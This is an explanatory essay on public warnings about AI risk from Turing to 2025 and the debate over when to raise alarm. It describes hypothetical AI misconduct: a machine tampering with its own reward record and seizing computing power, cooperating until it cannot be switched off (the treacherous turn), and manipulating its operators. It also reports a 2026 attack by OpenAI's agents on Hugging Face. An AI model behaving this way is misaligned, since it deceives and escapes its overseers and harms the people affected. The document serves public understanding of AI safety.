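# Public warnings about AI risk and the debate over when to raise them

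## Who has warned about AI, and what they asked for

Scientists, engineers, company founders and writers have publicly warned that advanced AI could escape human control or end human life. These warnings go back at least to the early 1950s, when only a handful of electronic computers existed. Critics have answered that the warnings come too early, focus on the wrong dangers, or serve the interests of the people who make them. Much of the disagreement is about whether a danger deserves public alarm before anyone can observe it, and what anyone should do about it in the meantime.

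A few terms recur throughout. A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A capable system can still be misaligned, just as a navigation program can efficiently find the fastest route to the wrong town. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part matters because some of those who gave warnings feared a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything. In the full warning, someone builds a superintelligence, its alignment is faulty, people find that they cannot switch it off, and the damage is permanent, though few of the texts below include every step.

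### From Turing to Joy, 1951–2000

Warnings that machines could take over are older than the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2012), includes a timeline of early arguments that begins in 1863 with the English writer Samuel Butler. Butler predicted that machines would in time hold "the real supremacy over the world", and he urged his readers to destroy every one of them. The scientists who took up the theme ninety years later repeated his prediction but did not call for machines to be destroyed.

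Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the digital computer, was among the first to warn about AI. His talk *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951), which the BBC's Third Programme broadcast on 15 May 1951, started from the fact that a digital computer with enough storage and speed, and the right program, can imitate any other calculating machine. He reasoned that if the brain is a sort of machine whose behaviour could in principle be calculated, a computer can imitate it too. Turing guessed that this would need a machine at least a hundred times as large as the computer at Manchester, and he admitted that nobody knew how to write the program. He still thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that an examiner would have great difficulty telling it from a man.

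Turing raised the danger late in the talk, when he discussed why people dislike the idea. A machine might think more intelligently than we do, he said, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power "at strategic moments", the species would feel humbled. He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, which nobody worries about because, though possible in theory, it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote".

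In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing acknowledged that the prospect of thinking machines could cause anxiety, and he refused to offer the usual comfort that some human trait would always be beyond them. He closed by saying that trying to build a thinking machine would help people find out how they themselves think. In a second 1951 lecture, which lukeprog excerpts, he went further and said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Neither the first lecture nor the excerpt from the second proposes a remedy.

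Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described how control might fail. He cited existing programs that learned checkers and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that the programmer had already lost fully effective control of them.

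Wiener saw two sources of trouble. The first was that a machine may finish its task before anyone understands how it works, so criticism comes too late, just as a driver who brakes too slowly hits the wall. The second, which decades later became known as the alignment problem, was that a machine may carry out its instructions literally and produce something nobody wanted. Wiener illustrated this with the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and cannot stop it, and with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. His industrial example was a bottle factory that its owner programs for maximum output, and which bankrupts him by making bottles he cannot sell. He also considered a machine built to fight a nuclear war. Its designers could not train it on real experience and would have to use a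 war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country were destroyed. Wiener therefore argued that people "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

Wiener passed on his friends' estimate that a machine would play master chess in 10 to 25 years, but declined to give a date of his own. He asked readers to use their imagination to examine where the full use of the new techniques might lead, and to distrust the assumption that faster is better. He did not propose a law, an institution or a halt.

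I. J. Good, a statistician who broke German codes with Turing during the war, supplied the argument that most later warnings borrow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) was about how to build such a machine. Good defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, which is close to what "superintelligence" means now. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then do the same, is now called recursive self-improvement. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which was 35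 years away and a much shorter deadline than Turing's.

Good nevertheless wanted the machine soon. His paper opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and it mentions the danger only in a condition at the end of his most famous sentence, which says the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that quotations usually leave out that condition. Barrat reads the opening claim as a product of its time, when Good had seen early computers help win a war and hoped a cleverer machine could deal with the nuclear arms race.

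In a 1970 essay, also excerpted by lukeprog, Good argued that even a small chance of an early ultraintelligent machine would have such large consequences that "it is not too early to entertain the possibility". He wanted an association to study the matter and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Turing had suggested in passing that one could always cut the power. Good replied that a clever machine could recommend its own operators, have them well paid, replace them in time with robots, and have its critics ridiculed or locked up. By 1998 he had lost his optimism. In a biographical note that Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good wrote that "survival" in his earlier sentence should probably be "extinction", since international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. He compared humanity to lemmings and made no proposals for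 avoiding that outcome.

Most of the other entries in Muehlhauser's timeline, which runs to 1993, fit the same pattern of warning about a danger without calling for organised action against it. In 1966 a writer named Cade predicted that rival nations would hand their decisions to machines for fear of being dominated by nations that already had. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but he argued for going ahead because he thought a fast-growing civilisation had the best chance against viruses and asteroids. Only Butler, and Good in 1970, both warned of the danger and called for organised action against it. The timeline consists of extracts and is incomplete by its compiler's own account, so the other writers may have made proposals elsewhere. The full texts by Turing and Wiener do fit the pattern.

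Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, traced his unease about technology to a meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. In a short talk in October 1999, *Technology and humanity reach crossroads*, he predicted that by 2029 manufacturers should be able to make computers a million times more powerful than the personal computers of the day. A longer version, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), appeared in the magazine *Wired* the following April. In it, he named robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as threats that could make humans "an endangered species". All three, in his view, could create products that copy themselves. He compared his position with that of the physicists who built the atomic bomb and then watched the project continue under its own momentum. He called for "relinquishment", by which he meant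 giving up the most dangerous lines of research altogether.

### Physicists, founders and a research agenda, 2014–2015

For more than a decade after Joy's essay, no comparable public figure took up the subject. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking published an article in *The Independent* with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They cited Good's argument and wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They compared the response to AI to hearing that a superior alien civilisation would arrive in a few decades and simply telling it to call on arrival. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risk. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

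Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, gave the warning that newspapers remembered when he spoke at MIT in October 2014. He called AI probably the biggest existential threat and compared its developers to a man who summons a demon, sure that his pentagram and holy water will control it. He thought some national or international regulatory oversight might be wise. A month later, in a website comment that soon disappeared, he wrote that there was a risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates was more measured when he answered questions from the public in January 2015. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he said could be good, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. He did not call for any specific action, but said he did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

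After these remarks by individuals, the first of the open letters appeared on 12 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had helped found to reduce existential risks, had drafted it and circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico a week earlier. More than 150 people originally signed it, including Hawking, Musk, Russell, Google's research director Peter Norvig and the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

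The text was deliberately mild. Tegmark wanted common ground between people who considered superintelligence an existential risk and people such as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided talk of danger was giving the field a bad name. Etzioni also signed. The four paragraphs mention the possible end of disease and poverty before "pitfalls", and the signatories asked for research. A twelve-page annex sorts this research under familiar engineering questions: whether a system was built correctly, whether it was the right system to build, and whether it can still be fixed if it was built wrong. Loss of control to a superintelligence appears near the end of the annex, as a possibility worth investigating. Another signatory, Bart Selman of Cornell University, said the aim was to inform policymakers and the public without alarming them.

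### Pause, priority, prohibition, 2023–2025

The tone changed in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a second letter. A week earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the leading frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly.

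The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" warned of dangers ranging from machine-made propaganda and the automation of jobs to human obsolescence and loss of control of civilisation. It asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and cited human cloning and the alteration of the human germline as precedents for stopping. It gave no date for the worst outcomes, but argued that the pause was urgent because existing models were already "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". It also asked for independent audits, tracking of large pools of computing power, and public money for safety research. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not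 sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had argued for two decades that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, thought the request too weak and wanted the pause to be indefinite.

On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. He had spent his career on neural networks, the technique behind every current frontier model, and said he was leaving so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google. He feared the spread of false images and text, the loss of jobs and, in the longer term, systems more intelligent than people, which he now thought were much nearer than he once had. He said a company or a state could develop dangerous AI in secret, whereas outsiders have some chance of detecting nuclear weapons. He also said developers should not scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control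 them.

Four weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word sentence with Hinton's name near the top of the list of signatories. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested the format. An accompanying note explained that people still found it hard to speak openly about the most severe risks and that the sentence should make it easier. More than 100 professors of AI signed. So did the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the March letter. The sentence gives no date or mechanism and commits nobody to any particular measure, which probably explains much of its broad support. Altman had criticised the March letter for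 lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed, an objection that did not apply here because the sentence did not call for a pause.

Requests to governments became more specific in the autumn of 2025. On 22 September the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced a call for "red lines", or internationally agreed bans on certain uses and behaviours of AI, in a speech at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. More than 200 politicians and scientists had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. Hinton, Bengio and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba were among them. The signatories warned of risks including engineered pandemics, mass manipulation and unemployment, as well as loss of control. They left governments to decide the exact lines but suggested some, such as bans on AI systems that copy themselves without permission and on AI in command of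 nuclear weapons. They asked governments to reach an agreement, with means of enforcing it, by the end of 2026.

A month later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing it until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". They feared outcomes ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to extinction. Their time frame came from several AI companies, which had said they meant to build superintelligence within the coming decade. The signatories were the most politically diverse so far, and included Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

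| Warning | Danger named | Comparison | How near | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Machines outthink and supersede people | Pigs or rats overtaking humans | Within a millennium, if at all | None |
| Wiener, 1960 | Fast, literal-minded machines pursue the wrong purpose | Sorcerer's apprentice, the monkey's paw | No date | Imagination and care about purposes |
| Good, 1965 | Intelligence explosion with a machine that is not docile | None central to the argument | Probably before 2000 | Build it early; in 1970, an association to study safeguards |
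| Joy, 2000 | Self-copying robots, organisms and nanomachines | The atomic scientists | Around 2030 | Give up the most dangerous research |
| Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, May 2014 | Superintelligence that nobody can control | The arrival of aliens | No date; perhaps decades | Serious research |
| Musk, October 2014 | "Biggest existential threat" | Summoning a demon | Five to ten years (comment of November 2014) | Some regulatory oversight |
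| Gates, January 2015 | Superintelligence | None | A few decades after machines take over many jobs | None beyond concern |
| Open letter, January 2015 | "Pitfalls", including loss of control | None central to the text | No date | Research on safe and beneficial AI |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, obsolescence, loss of control | Human cloning, germline changes | Current models already compete with people | Six-month pause, audits, oversight |
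| Hinton, May 2023 | False content, lost jobs, systems smarter than people | Nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect | Much nearer than he had believed | No further scaling until developers understand control |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | Extinction | Pandemics and nuclear war | No date | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| Red lines, September 2025 | Engineered pandemics, manipulation, loss of control | None central to the text | Agreement needed by the end of 2026 | International bans on certain uses and behaviours |
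| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Disempowerment, loss of liberties, extinction | None | Companies aim for the coming decade | Prohibition until science and the public agree |

### Who speaks, and what they ask for

Over these seven decades, the warnings came from people increasingly involved in building AI. Turing, Wiener and Good knew as much about computers as anyone alive, but nobody could yet begin to build the machine they feared. Joy made computers and software, but not AI. Of those who gave individual warnings in 2014 and January 2015, the best known were a physicist and two businessmen from other industries, and only Russell was an AI researcher. DeepMind's founders signed the open letter of January 2015. By May 2023, the signatories included the heads of the three companies whose systems had prompted the alarm and two of the scientists whose methods those companies used.

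The requests generally grew stronger over the same period, from reflection in 1960 to research in 2015, a pause in 2023 and a prohibition in 2025. There were exceptions. Butler and Joy had asked for the most drastic remedy long before, and the extinction statement of May 2023 was a weaker request than the pause letter of March. Shorter forecasts did not reliably lead to stronger demands either, since Good expected the machine within 35 years and wanted people to build it quickly.

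The comparisons used in these warnings may have mattered as much as their dates. Wiener used the tale of the monkey's paw, which teaches people to be careful what they wish for, and that is roughly what he recommended. States already have treaties, agencies and budgets for nuclear war and pandemics, so anyone who compares AI to them is implicitly asking governments to act.

The two changes also conflict. All three chief executives signed the sentence that required nothing specific of them, but none signed the letter that would have stopped their training runs for six months or the statement that would have forbidden the product they were working towards. Three documents are a small sample, and a person may decline to sign for reasons unrelated to commercial interest. Still, up to the end of 2025 the strictest demands came from scientists and public figures outside the companies' top management.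 In 2026 the heads of AI companies also called for a slower pace.

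## The case for raising the danger before it is visible

Most people who issued these warnings did so before anyone could point to a machine that had escaped control. Stuart Russell gave the best-known reply to the obvious objection that alarm can wait until such a machine is at least in sight. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an October 2019 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he argued that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long people will need to find and carry out a solution.

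Russell gave the example of a large asteroid found to be on course to hit the Earth in 2069. He wrote that nobody would wait until 2068 to begin, and that there would be a worldwide emergency project because no one could say in advance how long a defence would take. If the defence had a lead time of thirty years, meaning it took that long to prepare, work would have to start by 2039, even if there was no visible sign of danger that year. Russell was answering the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He replied that people were already planning the move to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

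In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell expanded the story of approaching aliens that he and Hawking had told five years earlier. In TIME's retelling, a superior civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30–50 years, and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. The 2014 article by Hawking, Russell and colleagues had ended by advising everyone to ask what they could do now to improve the odds.

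The alien story is closer to the case of AI than the asteroid story is, because the aliens give a twenty-year range for their arrival, while the date of an asteroid's impact can be calculated from its orbit. In both stories, though, everyone knows that something is coming. Astronomers could show doubters their measurements, but nobody has a comparable measurement for superintelligence. Russell therefore established only that if a danger is coming and preparing for it takes decades, there is no reason to delay just because the danger is decades away.

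### An invented example

An example with made-up numbers shows how the argument works and where it can fail. Suppose a dangerous AI system arrives in 10, 20, 50 or 100 years, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 respectively. Preparation takes 15 years, and people are safe only if they finish before the system arrives.

If the work takes 15 years and starts now, it will be too late only if the system arrives in year 10, which has a 10% chance of happening. If the work starts in ten years, it will finish in year 25 and also be too late for an arrival in year 20, which raises the chance of failure to 40%. Waiting therefore adds 30 percentage points to the chance of failure, even though the system is more likely than not to be at least fifty years away.

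Waiting might also make the job easier. In ten years researchers may have better tools, and machines to study that resemble the dangerous one. Suppose they could then do in 5 years what would take 15 today. They would still finish in year 15, with the same 10% chance of failure as if they had started at once, and would have had ten years for other work.

| Start | Work needed | Finished in | Arrivals that come too soon | Chance of failure |
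|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 15 years | Year 15 | Year 10 | 10% |
| In 10 years | 15 years | Year 25 | Years 10 and 20 | 40% |
| In 10 years | 5 years | Year 15 | Year 10 | 10% |

More generally, people who wait *s* years and then need *L(s)* years of work will finish in year *s + L(s)*, and they fail if the danger arrives before then. They will finish no later than if they had started today only if waiting shortens the work by at least *s* years. In the example, a slightly smaller reduction is enough because the danger has only four possible dates. After a ten-year wait, a nine-year job would still be done before year 20, but a twelve-year job would not, and the chance of failure would return to 40%.

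None of the three plans helps if the system arrives in year 10. Anyone who thinks AI is only a few years away therefore cannot use lead time to defend a fifteen-year research programme. They would have to finish the work faster or delay the system's arrival. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter asked for a delay.

### Does waiting make the work easier?

Two people can agree on every arrival date in the example and still disagree about when to start, because they disagree about how much the work will shrink. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander took up that disagreement in 2015, in an essay in favour of starting safety research at once. He reduced the case to five premises:

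1. If humanity does not destroy itself, it will eventually create human-level AI.
2. Progress will then continue until AI is far above human level.
3. Such AI will eventually overpower humanity so completely that our survival depends on whether its goals are aligned with ours.
4. Research that improves the chances of getting this right is possible now.
5. Since it is possible, people probably should begin, because it is unwise to leave it until the need is clear and present.

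Alexander put more than 95% on each of the first three steps and around 50% on the last two. He did not multiply these figures, but if 50% applies to each of the last two, the probability of the whole chain is between 21% and 25%. Although that makes the conclusion unlikely, it is a high probability for a danger of this size.

His readers mostly accepted the first three premises and disputed the fourth. One objection was that safety research done in 2015 could look quaint to the engineers who eventually build the dangerous machine. Similarly, if Alan Turing had tried to solve computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock up their punch cards where German spies could not read them.

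Alexander replied that the early task was to find out what kinds of problem lay ahead, and that nobody was proposing to write the code for a machine of 2075. He thought some of these problems would affect almost any design. One was what he called wireheading. People with electrodes in certain regions of the brain will press the button that stimulates them thousands of times an hour and neglect everything else. A machine that learns from rewards could do something similar. If it were told to cure cancer, it might alter its own record of how many cancers it had cured, and then seize more computing power to store a larger number. Another problem was that a machine might obey instructions too literally, which was Wiener's old worry about the monkey's paw. A third was that anyone could control a machine that calculates expected gains by promising or threatening something enormous enough, however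 improbable. Alexander argued that people had already identified these problems by thinking about them, so useful early work was possible.

He was right that people can find problems early, but they may not be able to solve them early. He admitted that the answers so far were at a much lower level than the questions. Some of the problems he chose have also proved more relevant than others. Developers train today's frontier models partly on rewards, and they catch models gaming those rewards. Puzzles about enormous, improbable threats have been much less relevant to the systems that companies went on to build.

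Alexander gave three reasons for the fifth premise, all of which cast doubt on the idea that waiting makes the work much easier. The first was that evidence from weaker machines could mislead. A machine that people can still switch off does best by cooperating with them, but it may stop once they can no longer switch it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. Alexander compared it to heroin, which evolution had not prepared animals to resist because no animal had been clever enough to make it. The second reason was speed. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in days or months, nobody would have time to study the first human-level systems. The third was that hard problems take longer than expected. In 1956 the founders of the field allowed two months for a project that included teaching computers to use language. When Alexander wrote, a survey of researchers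 put human-level AI at around 2040, only 25 years away.

The first two reasons depend on contested ideas about how AI will develop. The third is an ordinary observation about research that would apply even if AI improved slowly and its faults were easy to see.

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the strongest account of the other side, though he was equally worried about extinction. In 2014 he asked when an hour of work against existential risk does the most good. His answer began with what he called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. A researcher who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that another kind mattered more, that mainstream engineers would have done the work anyway, or that new tools would have made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research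 done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

If that figure meant that later work goes ten times faster, the 15 years in the invented example would shrink to 18 months, and people could wait eighteen years and still finish before year 20. But Ord was estimating the value of an hour of labour, not the length of a project. Some research has to be done in order, so extra staff at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord called this "serial depth" and said it was the factor he was least sure of. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. His tenth was also a judgement with no data behind it, about a danger he placed 25 to 35 years away, and the discount should shrink as the danger comes closer.

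Ord still thought some kinds of early work could be worth ten times as much as later work. These include finding out which problems matter, training people, raising money and recruiting others. He later added an argument from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt for doing some specific research early. If AI arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on its safety by then, so each of them will have counted for more. In the invented example, this would justify giving extra weight to the possibility that AI arrives in year 20, because a small early effort could make the most difference in that case.

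### Waiting for a sign

Anyone who prefers to wait before warning about AI needs some way of knowing when to stop waiting. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there would be none for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He predicted that no event short of a working AGI would make everyone agree that it was time to act.

Yudkowsky based the argument on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, some alone and some in groups of three. According to the psychology textbook of CNM, an American community college, they let in white smoke through a vent after a few minutes and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room. Someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups, according to the textbook. Yudkowsky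 added that 75% of people who sat alone responded, but only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care.

Yudkowsky argued that people hesitate to react to possible danger because they are embarrassed to look frightened by something harmless. Each person tries to seem calm while checking on the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But he argued that people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for going. He thought that people who meant to take AI seriously "later" were waiting for a similar alarm, and that they would only ever get ambiguous signs that someone could explain away.

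Yudkowsky argued that inventions often seem distant even to their inventors until shortly before they work. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped build the aeroplane. Yudkowsky also argued that AI researchers judged the distance to AGI by how hard their own work felt, and that work at the frontier always feels hard. He once asked a panel of well-known researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

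*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) had made a similar point with a case from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on radioactivity, dismissed hopes of drawing power from the atom as "the merest moonshine". The next day the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. Russell concluded that an expert may declare something impossible only hours before someone has the idea that makes it possible. He granted that this did not prove AI would end the world.

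Stories like these show that an expert's confident "not for decades" is weak evidence. They are much less useful for judging how often such experts are wrong, because people remember Rutherford and Wright for having been wrong. Yudkowsky conceded that others had said flight was decades away when it really was. Szilard had his idea within hours of Rutherford's dismissal, but he did not demonstrate the nuclear reaction he needed until March 1939, and Hiroshima came twelve years after his walk. A physicist who took the idea seriously in 1933 would have had time to prepare, though almost nobody else would have seen a reason to.

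The smoke-room result is fairly secure. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident*, a virtual-reality study, notes that researchers have confirmed many times that people help less when others are present, and cites a review of 105 studies. Those studies concern help for a victim, however, and the people in the smoke were themselves in danger. The explanation is open to dispute. According to Katja Grace (2021), who surveys AI researchers, Darley and Latané leaned towards thinking that people read an unclear signal as harmless when others seem relaxed. If so, better information would help more than Yudkowsky allowed.

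Grace objected mainly to the idea of the alarm. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, she noted, a real fire alarm rang and the people surrounded by actors still stayed in their seats. She suggested that when people do leave a building, it is often because someone in authority tells them to, because the noise is unbearable, or because they were asleep and had not noticed the fire. Concern about other dangers has mostly grown without a single alarm to set it off. A few scientists worried about experiments that combine the DNA of different organisms, and they argued with opponents for some time before the field met to discuss safeguards. Concern about the ozone layer had been building before the American National Academy of Sciences backed it in a 1976 report. Grace agreed that fear of embarrassment slows the growth of concern, but she saw no sign that it stops it.

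She also thought that a respected person's warning came closer to a fire alarm than any technical advance. People could argue about what it meant when a computer program beat the world's best Go players, but when Stephen Hawking said that AI was a danger, he took responsibility for the judgement, and others could repeat it without staking their own reputations. This gives public warnings a purpose that research papers do not have, and the sponsors of the 2023 extinction statement had much the same purpose in mind.

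Events since 2017 fit parts of both accounts. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an introductory article, notes that AI systems have passed various benchmarks once proposed as alarms without most people concluding that AGI was imminent. It adds that some saw the release of ChatGPT as a partial alarm, because public awareness rose and safety received much more attention afterwards. The incidents of 2026, above all the July attack by OpenAI's own agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, came closer to a full alarm. By September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly calling for a slower pace, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and President Trump rejected guardrails.

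No alarm has rung, then, by Yudkowsky's own standard. But he required a sign that everyone recognises and that makes action acceptable to all, and hardly any event in the history of technology would qualify. His more specific predictions have done worse. He expected any general panic to begin with something like a Hollywood film and to fix on trivial dangers, but the concern of 2023 and 2026 followed from what real systems had done. He also expected the heads of leading AI groups to keep ridiculing fears of extinction almost to the end, and several of them now voice those fears. Grace's account of concern building slowly fits these years better. That does not show that concern is building fast enough, and Grace herself doubted that the process was obviously up to the task.

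### From research to public alarm

Russell's argument implies that people should start early on whatever takes longest. In 2015 Alexander thought that meant research, and he wanted philosophers, mathematicians and neuroscientists to do it. He was not sure that publicity was needed, and suspected that the typical viewer of a film about killer robots was doing more harm than good. In *Book Review*, about *Human Compatible*, he quoted a passage that Russell had included comparing sceptics and believers. According to the passage, both camps wanted "a couple of bright people" to start on the problem, without panic or a ban on AI research, and they differed only in which point they put first.

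The case for early preparation extends to winning public support if the slowest part is political, because treaties and regulators take decades to establish. Ord's analysis offers some support for this. Influence, money and committed supporters remain useful whatever form the danger takes, so the difficulty of foreseeing that form hardly affects their value. He thought an hour spent recruiting people early could yield a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. Russell came to see public warnings as a way of building political support. He told TIME in 2023 that the pause letter and other scientists' concern had made governments receptive, and that at the end of March "humanity returned to the office". He had signed the letter himself, so he was hardly a neutral judge of its effect.

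A mistaken alarm also does more harm than mistaken research. If the danger turns out to be remote, the research will have occupied a few dozen people for some years, while a campaign for a halt asks governments and whole industries to give something up. The case for a halt therefore needs more evidence that the danger is real and that a halt would reduce it, and the need for lead time is not evidence of either.

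The argument for starting early also does not settle how much effort is due. Alexander did not want civilisation's entire resources spent on AI safety, but he thought the existing amount absurdly small, and pointed out that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as anyone had ever spent on the problem. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, argues that people need not wait for certainty about when AI will transform the world, and should spread their work across a portfolio suited to a wide range of dates. How large that portfolio should be depends on how probable the danger is. In the invented example, starting now rather than in ten years cuts the chance of failure by 30 percentage points if the work stays the same length. Someone who sees only a one-in-ten chance that the system would be dangerous should count that as 3 points. That may still justify a great deal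 of spending when extinction is at stake, but people have to estimate the probability of danger some other way.

Grace asked her readers to suppose that fear of looking foolish partly explained their calm about things such as soil loss, nanotechnology, chemicals in paint, and the conspiracy theory that Democratic politicians drink the blood of children. People may well be too relaxed about most risks because others are watching, but that bias affects them whether or not a particular danger is real.

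## The case that the alarm is premature

People who think the alarm is premature make one or more of four claims: that the danger is too distant for anyone to work on usefully, that work done now will concern the wrong kind of machine, that people will have later chances to intervene, and that raising the alarm itself does harm. Few of them say that machines could never be dangerous. Each claim can hold without the others. For example, someone who no longer believes that dangerous AI is centuries away may still believe that hospitals, banks and armies will adopt it slowly enough to correct their mistakes. Since 2015, the debate has largely shifted from how distant the danger is to whether people will have time to correct mistakes.

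### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, whose remark about Mars provoked Russell's reply, had taught AI at Stanford University and built it at Google before he joined the Chinese search company Baidu. In 2015 a reporter asked him about the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In hundreds of years people might have colonised Mars and be dying of its pollution, which would make the problem urgent, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He said evil AI might also come in hundreds or thousands of years.

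Ng thought human-level AI was far off for a technical reason. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had by then been trained on nearly every text that existed in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn very differently, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas.

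Ng repeated the comparison in San Francisco in March 2016, a day after a Google program beat a champion at Go. In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Higginbotham (2016) reports that Ng did not object to committees that studied killer robots, but did not want to sit on one. He expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years, and suggested a basic income, or paying people to study. So he was willing to warn the public about a danger if he could see how existing technology would produce it.

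Ng was right that the field needed new ideas, but finding them did not take centuries. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which translate well. He was also right that machines learn less efficiently than people, and frontier models are still trained on vastly more text than any human reads. But that inefficiency was a poor guide to how soon they would become capable. Prominent sceptics now rarely talk of centuries.

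A 2024 survey cited in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) is a separate answer to his doubt about whether anyone could do useful work. It covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, and 72% of them wanted the field to give safety research more priority. Most of the researchers were academics with no company affiliation. The survey is good evidence that the field no longer regards such research as a waste of time, but not that the research will succeed.

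After the extinction statement of May 2023, Ng wrote publicly, "Honestly, I don't get how AI poses this risk," and asked whom he should talk to about it. He and Hinton then reported agreeing that AI models understand the world and that researchers should try to reach a consensus about risk, as climate scientists have. Later that year, Ng described giving GPT-4 a pretend function for starting a nuclear war and telling it to reduce carbon emissions. It never called the function and proposed things like a publicity campaign instead.

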